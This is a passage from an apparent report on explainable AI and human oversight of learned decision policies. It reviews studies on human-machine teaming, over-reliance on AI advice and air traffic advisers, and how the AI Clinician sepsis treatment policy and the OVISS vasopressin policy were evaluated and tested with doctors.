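*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested how much reading explanations during a task hinders the work. In the building game Minecraft, a person and a simulated robot had to build a house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The robot gathered materials and made parts, but only the person could build the house. The researchers wrote the robot's policy by hand as small decision trees, each with four possible outcomes.

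In the first study, 48 people watched three recordings of about ten minutes each. One had no explanation, one had a short phrase about what the robot was doing, and one showed the decision trees with the active branches highlighted. Each recording stopped every two minutes for questions. The explanations improved people's awareness of how the robot makes its decisions and what it will do next, but not their perception of the current situation, since they could already see both players' screens.

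In the second study, participants had to build the house while the explanations were on screen. Novices benefited from explanations, but the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts performed worse with explanations than without. Paleja and colleagues conclude that paying attention to the explanations hurt the experts' performance more than the extra knowledge helped it.

The explanations were accurate, because the tree on the screen was the robot's actual policy. People could learn from the tree while they watched, as a certification reviewer does, but it hindered experts when they had to act. Explanations may hinder experienced air traffic controllers in the same way. However, someone building a house in Minecraft can recover from most of the robot's mistakes, so understanding the robot matters less there than in air traffic control. The result justifies measuring controllers' performance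 with and without explanations, but not withholding explanations from all experts.

### What PolicyExplainer measured

Users can also ask for explanations. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2022) presented PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers three questions about an agent: why it took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. PolicyExplainer fits a decision tree to the agent's choices in all states and displays the relevant path through the tree as a coloured band. It also shows how many states the same explanation applies to.

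Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared these diagrams with written explanations for an agent that drives a taxi on a small grid. They completed nine trials with each format and said when they thought they understood the answer.

| Question | Average time with diagrams | Average time with text |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
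| Why not another? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When this action? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

The times for text make it look faster than it was, because they exclude trials in which participants gave up. Everyone who finished a trial interpreted the explanation correctly, and the students rated the diagrams significantly higher than the text for understanding, trust and ease.

Forty seconds may still be too long for a controller. In that time, each aircraft in the earlier example flies more than 5 miles. The controller would have time for one such question about a conflict five minutes away, but not for one about every recommendation in a busy sector.

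Three researchers who study HIV and vaccines examined an agent that chooses one of two types of drug, both, or neither. Over several weeks, they discussed it with someone who operated the interface for them. They found the interface easy to use and interpreted its explanations correctly. Two said the questions helped them think through different views, and one expert suggested showing confidence values instead of Q-values.

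None of this shows that the agent's drug choices were good, or that the researchers would have noticed bad ones. The students' ratings have the same limitation. Mishra and colleagues asked whether the explanations increased trust but did not compare trust in good and bad recommendations, so a persuasive explanation of a bad policy might have scored just as well.

### When people rely too much or too little

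Over-reliance means accepting advice one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice one should have accepted. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) summarise earlier research in which explanations often made people over-rely on AI advice, because many users lack the knowledge to judge an explanation. They tested whether looking for an AI system's errors beforehand would help people judge its advice.

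The system classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake and highlighted the ten words that most influenced its answer. The researchers recruited 324 people online and analysed the results of the 234 who passed all attention checks. Participants judged ten reviews, first alone and then with the system's advice, which was right 80% of the time. Next, 177 of them debugged eight further examples by marking whether the advice was right and correcting the highlighting, and then saw the right answers. The other 57 simply judged the same eight reviews. Finally, everyone judged ten new ones. These are the results for the people who had debugged the system:

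| | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the system's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the system was wrong | 64% | 61% |

Only the drop in accuracy was clearly significant, and none of the researchers' three hypotheses held. After debugging, people seem to have accepted good advice less often without getting better at rejecting bad advice.

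The exercise may have been misleading, because the system was wrong in four of the eight debugging examples but only two of every ten ordinary ones. He and colleagues chose the higher rate to encourage critical thinking, and they suspect that seeing so many errors early on put people off. But participants had underestimated the system from the start. Across all groups, they thought it had been right on about 5.8 of the ten reviews both before and after the exercise, when it had been right on eight.

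The experiment involved single classifications, not an agent whose actions affect what happens next. Still, it suggests that pilots and controllers who help inspect a policy may need to practise with an ordinary mix of good and bad recommendations before they work with it, because they will have seen its worst failures more often during inspection than they would in normal use.

Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the advice, as reviewers do in AAR/AI. He and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which cognitive forcing (measures that force people to think) reduced over-reliance. A controller could do this during training or in quiet traffic. When several conflicts occur at once, deciding on each before seeing the advice would remove most of the benefit of having an adviser.

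### Teaching the policy before the shift

If there is no time to explain during the task, users have to learn the policy beforehand. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) tried a method from mathematics teaching in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. The 39 participants learned to predict the behavior of two simulated robots, one of which delivers packages on a grid and is penalized for crossing mud.

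All participants watched the same demonstrations and answered practice questions with feedback. One group only predicted the robot's route. A second group also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and then corrected it. Most of the wrong routes were common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud when the robot would go around it. Everyone took a test right afterward, and 30 people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

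Teaching with errors made no significant difference to either test, to the change between them, or to how hard people found the learning. The two groups that wrote explanations did slightly better on the second test, while the group that only made predictions did slightly worse. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but with only eight to twelve people per group it could easily be chance. The study was also too small to show that the method doesn't work.

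Participants who reasoned in their written explanations about the robot's rewards and costs generally predicted its behavior better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This may only show that better learners reason that way. Still, teaching controllers how the adviser weighs separation against staying on route seems more promising than showing them more examples, because they could apply that knowledge to unfamiliar traffic.

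### One method for both moments

EASA allows an applicant to use the same explanation method for development and operation. In medicine, the *AI Airlock Explainability Simulation Report* from the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, keeps the usual division, with global explanations for regulators and local ones mainly for clinicians and end users.

Reusing the certification explanation during operation has two advantages. If an expert has checked every branch of a decision tree, a controller who sees the branch that applies now gets a reason that has already been examined. There is also only one explanation program to test. PolicyExplainer can be used in both settings because it can answer a reviewer who asks "when does the agent do this?" and a user who asks "why did it do this now?"

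But explanations need different measures of success at design time and at run time. At design time, an explanation succeeds if it exposes a fault, even if it destroys the reviewer's trust in the agent. At run time, developers may be tempted to measure success by how often users accept the agent's recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 980 good recommendations and 20 bad ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
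|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 890 | 974 |
| Good recommendations overridden | 98 | 20 |
| Bad recommendations accepted | 8 | 14 |

The explanations have raised acceptance from 89% to 97%, and a survey would probably show more trust, but they have also nearly doubled the number of bad recommendations that users accept. If an unnecessary override causes a short detour and an accepted error puts two aircraft too close together, the explanations have made the system worse. Raising trust helps only when the recommended action is good, so a trial has to report acceptance separately for good and bad recommendations.

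Developers can therefore reasonably use the same explanation method for certification and operation if they adapt the amount of detail and test the method for each purpose. A reviewer's approval of the full tree is not evidence that a controller will make better decisions with one branch of it.

### Certifying the explanation itself

A run-time explanation can change what the user does, so an error in it can cause an accident even if the policy is sound. For example, a controller given a false reason for a necessary turn might override it. The certifying authority should therefore treat the program that produces the explanations as part of the system.

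Some checks need no human participants. For example, the adviser's display states that no turn would be necessary if B were 4 miles further back. The developer can move B in the simulator, query the policy again and check whether it still recommends a turn. Repeating this for thousands of crossings gives the share of such statements that are true of the policy. The developer should report that share separately for bad recommendations, which the controller most needs to judge correctly. If a separate model produces the explanations, the developer has to repeat the test every time the policy is retrained, because that model may still describe the old policy.

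An explanation can correctly describe the agent's reason for a recommendation and still be wrong about where the aircraft are. The agent recommended the turn because it expected the aircraft to pass 2.8 miles apart, but B's position was 30 seconds out of date, and the aircraft are actually on course to collide. Validity therefore has to cover the data as well as the policy, and the display should show how old B's position is.

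Only a test with controllers can show whether they make better decisions with the explanations. Half of them could work with explanations and half without, in simulated traffic that includes known bad recommendations. If half the recommendations were bad, the test would be short, but controllers would soon become suspicious of every recommendation. At a more realistic rate of one in 50, the developer would need 5,000 recommendations in each group to observe 100 decisions about bad ones.

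## A sepsis treatment policy, reviewed before use and tested with doctors

The AI Clinician is a learned policy that recommends drug doses for patients with sepsis, a condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Its critics and developers have since examined the whole policy, and intensive-care doctors have prescribed treatment while viewing its recommendations on a screen.

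Doctors support the circulation in sepsis with intravenous fluids and, if those are not enough, with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors still debate both the target and the balance between the two treatments. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, while excess fluid builds up in the body and can also make organs fail.

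### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

The developers used the records of 17,083 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block by 48 variables, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and age. A clustering program sorted similar blocks into 750 groups, which are the policy's states. Each action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible actions.

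| Level | Fluid (mL in four hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg of body weight per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1–50 | Up to 0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

The program counted how often each action had led from one state to another, and ignored any transition that occurred fewer than five times. It received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died, with no rewards in between. From these counts and rewards, it found the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

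The resulting policy is a table with only 750 entries, but a doctor could not review it like the gearbox table. A typical entry would read "state 212: fluid level 2, vasopressor level 3", where state 212 is a cluster of patients with similar values across 48 variables. Doctors therefore have to judge the policy by what it recommends for particular patients, or by its estimated results.

### Scoring a policy without treating anyone

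Trying an unproven policy on patients would be unethical, and there is no simulator of sepsis that doctors trust. Off-policy evaluation instead estimates how well a policy would do from the records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. The developers used importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done. A patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in the record:

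w = product of (probability that the policy takes the recorded action / probability that doctors take it)

estimated value = sum of (w × reward) / sum of w

Suppose there are 100 patients with four decisions each, and the policy always takes one particular action in each state. In this invented example, 97 patients received a different treatment at least once, so their weight is zero. The other three determine the estimate:

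| Patient | Share of doctors who choose the policy's treatment, at each decision | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 16 | 100 |
| B | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 16 | −100 |
| C | 10%, 20%, 50%, 50% | 200 | 100 |

The estimate is (1,600 − 1,600 + 20,000) / 232 = 86. Without patient C it would be 0, and if C had died it would be −86. The effective number of patients is 1.3 by a standard formula, which divides the squared sum of the weights by the sum of their squares.

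Patient C counts for so much because doctors rarely choose that treatment, and C has to stand in for everyone who would receive it under the policy. But C's doctors may have had a reason for choosing it that is not in the records. Perhaps C looked much healthier than the measurements suggested and would have survived anyway.

Real records are longer, averaging about 14 blocks. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, their decisions would match it throughout for only about one patient in 16,000. For the calculation, the developers therefore had the policy take its preferred action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the other 24 actions. A mismatch then greatly reduces a patient's weight, but not to zero. A decision that matches the policy counts almost 2,400 times as much as one that doesn't, if doctors choose the two treatments equally often.

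The developers built 500 versions of the policy from different groupings of the patients and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound. They then evaluated it on 79,073 stays in other American intensive-care units, where it scored 84.5 and the doctors scored 56.9. Testing on separate data reduces the risk of choosing a version that scored well by chance, but it doesn't protect against a fault in the evaluation method.

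### Why giving no drugs scored so well

The 2018 paper also scored a policy that never gives either drug. Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions. That result implies that septic patients do better without treatment, which no intensive-care doctor would believe.

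Jeter and colleagues could not get the code at the time, so they built their own version. They used data from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and divided it into one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. Their agent also scored well, but a plot of its recommendations for one patient showed that it advised no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which the patient's blood pressure was below 65.

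They blamed the evaluation and the design of the states. Importance sampling gives almost no weight to patients whom the policy would have treated differently, so a policy that disagrees with the doctors on the most difficult cases may barely be tested on them. Averaging over four-hour blocks can also hide the reason for a treatment. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same block, the average may look normal, and the program may learn that patients with normal blood pressure need vasopressors.

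In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues correctly replied that one patient, treated by a different model trained on different patients, proves nothing about the AI Clinician. They also explained that the no-drug policy benefits from being scored only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician cannot have benefited in quite the same way, because it recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them.

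This explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the evaluation can rank a plainly dangerous policy above doctors. The reply also cites a simulation of 2.5 million patients, run with the developers' model, that had a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. Those simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the match does not show that the model is right about patients who receive the policy's treatments.

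The reply also reports that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended action. The developers cite this to show that the policy avoids rare treatments. But in the other 237 states, at most 5% had chosen it, so each time a doctor did, the patient's weight was multiplied by about 20 or more. A few patients like C can then dominate the estimate.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the paper's claim that the policy was interpretable. The developers had ranked the variables that best predicted whether the policy would give a drug, and found them medically sensible. They conceded that such a ranking does not explain why a given patient should get a given dose. The developers also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

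### Showing doctors the records that matter most

If a few records can dominate an estimate, a doctor can check those few. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. They start from the observation, which they credit to a 2018 study, that off-policy evaluation in healthcare often cannot tell obviously good policies from obviously bad ones. The influence of a record is the relative change in the estimate when the program leaves that record out:

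influence of record j = |estimate without j − estimate| / |estimate|

In the example above, leaving out patient C changes the estimate from 86 to 0, an influence of 100%. Patient B's influence is 16% and patient A's is about 1%. With a threshold of 5%, a doctor would look at B and C.

Gottesman and colleagues mostly worked with a different kind of evaluation, which estimates the value of a treatment by averaging over similar patients who received it. Here a record is a single step, consisting of a patient's condition, the treatment and the condition that followed. Recalculating the estimate once for every record would take far too long, so they derived formulas that give each influence directly. The result leads to one of three conclusions:

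- If no record exceeds the threshold, the estimate is at least stable.
- If an influential record leads to a situation in which no similar patient received the policy's treatment, the data cannot support an evaluation, and no doctor needs to look at it.
- Otherwise, doctors judge whether the influential records show a typical response to treatment. If they don't, the researchers can correct or remove them, or reject the estimate.

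The team tried this on 346 intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. They evaluated a simple policy rather than the AI Clinician. The simple policy recommends whatever doctors most often did for the 50 most similar patients. The program flagged six of 6,863 records.

One influential record, which changed the estimate by 29%, showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure. In the surrounding hours the patient was alert, with steady blood pressure and normal urine output, so an intensive-care specialist concluded that the reading was a measurement error or a harmless dip. In another record, a patient deteriorated but received fluids only in the next time step, which the specialist attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the researchers corrected the two records, neither remained influential.

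This uses the expert's time very efficiently, since they had to read fewer than one record in 1,000. But it improves only the evaluation of the policy, and the specialist learned nothing about what the policy would do for the next patient. A stable estimate can still be wrong if doctors' unrecorded reasons for their decisions have a small effect on thousands of records rather than a large effect on one.

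### Turning hazards into tests

Experts can also state in advance what a policy must never do. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. The team included several of the AI Clinician's developers, as well as safety engineers who had worked on the safety argument for mechanical ventilation mentioned earlier. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, which covered giving too much or too little of each drug. They then searched 984,269 decision points in the Boston records for situations in which each hazard could arise.

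| Hazard | Situations | Doctors took the unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| A. No vasopressor and little or no fluid, with pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| B. Maximum vasopressor, with pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C. No fluid, with low pressure and signs of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| D. Maximum fluid, with normal pressure and signs of too much fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The original AI Clinician took the unsafe action less often than doctors for hazards A, B and D, and the difference for C was not significant. The team then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each unsafe action, which they set by trial and error. Across all four hazards, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions, while the original policy would have made 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

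The researchers emphasise that the retrained policy is 12% less likely than doctors to choose an unsafe action. But retraining removed only 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or about 6%, leaving 18,929. If the retrained policy did no worse than doctors on hazards B and D, these account for at most 6,503 of the remainder, and C for at most 661. That would leave at least 11,765 cases in which the policy would have given little or no treatment to a patient with a blood pressure below 55, or about 40% of all situations with pressure that low. Jeter and colleagues had the wrong model, but their worry about untreated low pressure was reasonable.

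A likely cause is that the policy has a single recommendation for each of its 750 states, so a patient with very low blood pressure may get the same dose as patients in the same state whose pressure is adequate. A larger penalty might not fix that. A program like the shields described earlier would block every recommendation that matches one of the four definitions, but it would sometimes block a justified decision.

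Some of the doctors' "unsafe" decisions were probably justified. Festor and colleagues note that doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high in patients with certain brain haemorrhages, and that the records probably still include some dying patients whose treatment had stopped. Other decisions may look unsafe only because of false readings like the one the specialist found. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and the team lists other hazards it did not test, such as giving fluid rapidly to patients with heart failure.

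Off-policy evaluation scored the retrained policy at 90, the original at 99.5 and the doctors at 0. The researchers conclude that the added safety hardly reduced performance. But if the scale still runs from −100 for death to 100 for survival, a score of 99.5 would mean almost nobody dies of sepsis. The counts of unsafe actions are much better evidence because they depend only on what the policy recommends, whereas off-policy evaluation has to guess what would have happened next.

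### What the advice does to a prescription

A doctor who receives a recommendation sees one patient and two suggested doses, one of fluid and one of vasopressor. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues tested how the AI Clinician's advice changes what doctors prescribe, using 86 intensive-care doctors with a median of 11 years' experience. Each doctor worked through 16 real cases on a computer, the first four for practice, and chose both doses for the next hour.

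Every doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each: the patient's data alone, the data with the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the data with the AI Clinician's recommendation, and the data with the recommendation and an explanation. Because different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, the researchers could measure how much each kind of information raised or lowered the average dose.

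| Added information | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The shifts were statistically significant with AI advice but not with other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation to the AI advice had no measurable further effect. Doctors spent about 80 seconds on a case under every condition, so they do not seem to have studied the explanation for long. On a scale from 1 to 5, trainees rated the explanations' usefulness at 2.2 and senior doctors at 2.0. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor followed the explained advice.

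The explanation was weak. It listed the five variables on which the patient came closest to the average for the assigned state, which helps explain why the program chose that state but not why it recommends that dose there. Some doctors said the listed variables made little physiological sense. The result is therefore poor evidence against explanations that compare the expected consequences of different doses.

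The experiment shows that experienced doctors change their prescriptions in response to this policy, so its errors could reach patients even though a doctor makes the final decision. It does not show that larger shifts produce better prescriptions, because the study had no correct doses to compare with. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which examines how clinicians respond to a model based on the AI Clinician, describes the effect of a treatment on an individual sepsis patient as largely unknowable.

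### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop such errors in a more realistic setting. Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each visited six patients in a simulated ward, with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse played by a researcher. They prescribed both drugs, saw a recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and prescribed again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

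The researchers wrote the advice themselves. Each doctor saw six cases, four with safe advice and two with unsafe advice that called for an extreme overdose or underdose. One unsafe recommendation was to sharply raise the vasopressor dose in a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves.

Doctors stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The paper's abstract reports that doctors rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases in which they only asked for a second opinion. The researchers assume that a senior colleague would have stopped those. About six unsafe recommendations got past both checks.

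Junior and senior doctors stopped similar shares of the unsafe advice, 79% and 83%. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to persuade the doctor to change the decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed the unsafe dose.

Unsafe advice would presumably be much rarer in practice than one case in three. If it made up 20 of every 1,000 recommendations, as in the earlier air traffic example, doctors stopping advice at the rates from the simulation would stop 17 of the 20 unsafe recommendations and 284 of the 980 safe ones, so only about one stop in 18 would be of unsafe advice.

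Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of these doctors looked, as the others' eye-tracking data were unusable. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommended doses. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance in such a small group. The doctors apparently recognised an extreme dose by comparing it with what they would have given, without needing an explanation.

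One of the four explanations showed the three past patients who had most influenced the recommendation. The doctors rated its usefulness 1.4 out of 4 on average, compared with 3.2 for the explanations in general. Gottesman and colleagues showed their specialist similar records, and the specialist used them to find two errors in the data. Such records seem more useful for checking data than for deciding on a dose.

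### What the review and the doctors could each catch

The 83% from the simulated ward does not apply to the AI Clinician's own unsafe recommendations. The researchers designed the advice in the simulation so that most specialists would consider it inappropriate, but many of the AI Clinician's mistakes look much more ordinary. The two kinds of scrutiny also miss different problems.

| Unsafe recommendation | Review of the policy | Doctors at the bedside |
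|---|---|---|
| Little or no treatment at very low pressure | A search finds every case in the records | May accept it, since doctors often did the same |
| Maximum vasopressor at high pressure | A search finds every case in the records | Likely to stop it |
| Rapid fluid for a patient with heart failure | Missed, because it was not among the four hazards | Could notice it from the notes or an examination |
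| A moderately wrong dose | Missed, because no agreed limit exists | Untested, and probably hard to notice |

The first row matters most. In the Boston records, doctors gave little or no treatment in more than half of the situations with a pressure below 55. Some had good reasons, but a doctor who would have waited anyway is unlikely to object when the policy recommends waiting. Doctors at the bedside are most likely to catch advice that differs from normal practice, while a written rule can also catch unsafe advice that they are used to.

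Doctors have the advantage in the third row, because they can examine the patient and may know things that no variable records. This only helps if they look, and in the simulated ward, doctors did not go back to the patient, the chart or the monitor any more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

### From the AI Clinician to vasopressin

FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists the AI Clinician's own hospital study as observational, with two sites and an estimated 15 participants. A study like this can check whether the system works with live data, but not whether it saves lives.

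A later study, known as OVISS, addressed a narrower decision, which was when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor if norepinephrine, the usual first one, is not enough. Doctors disagree about the timing. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to choose it. The study covered 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. The policy learned from 3,608 of them, all at five Californian hospitals, and the researchers evaluated it on the rest (summary in ESICM, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, 2025).

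Lesnick, who reviewed the study for the website JournalFeed, gives the main results:

| | Learned policy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who should get, or got, vasopressin | 87% | 31% |
| Median time after the start of shock | 4 hours | 5 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors had acted as the policy would have, after adjustment for other differences between patients. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to judging such studies, advises caution because this benefit is larger than earlier trials would suggest. In those trials, the relative risk of death with vasopressin and similar drugs was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04).

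The gap is smaller than it looks, because OVISS reports odds and the trials report risks. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, 19% lower odds reduce that to about 35%. This multiplies the risk by 0.88, which is just inside the trials' interval. The more serious problem, which also affected the AI Clinician, is that nobody assigned patients to follow the policy, so those whose treatment happened to match it may have differed from other patients in ways the records do not show. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care specialist Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show reinforcement learning to be better than clinicians at these decisions.

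Researchers plan to use the OVISS policy in clinical settings, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review from May 2026, concludes that the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment in sepsis is also mostly retrospective so far. A randomised trial with 2,012 participants, listed in Veeva's *precision resuscitation with crystalloids in sepsis*, tests fluid advice from an algorithm. The algorithm sorts patients into groups and triggers an alert for one group, so it is not a learned treatment policy.

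OVISS has one practical advantage over the AI Clinician because a doctor can state its main finding in a sentence: start vasopressin more often and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Researchers can test this finding without using the policy. The trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reaches either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min, though doctors can depart from the assigned threshold if a patient needs it. If the lower threshold saves lives, that would support the general direction of the policy's advice. Showing that the policy picks the right moment for each patient would still require a trial comparing its recommendations with a good fixed threshold.
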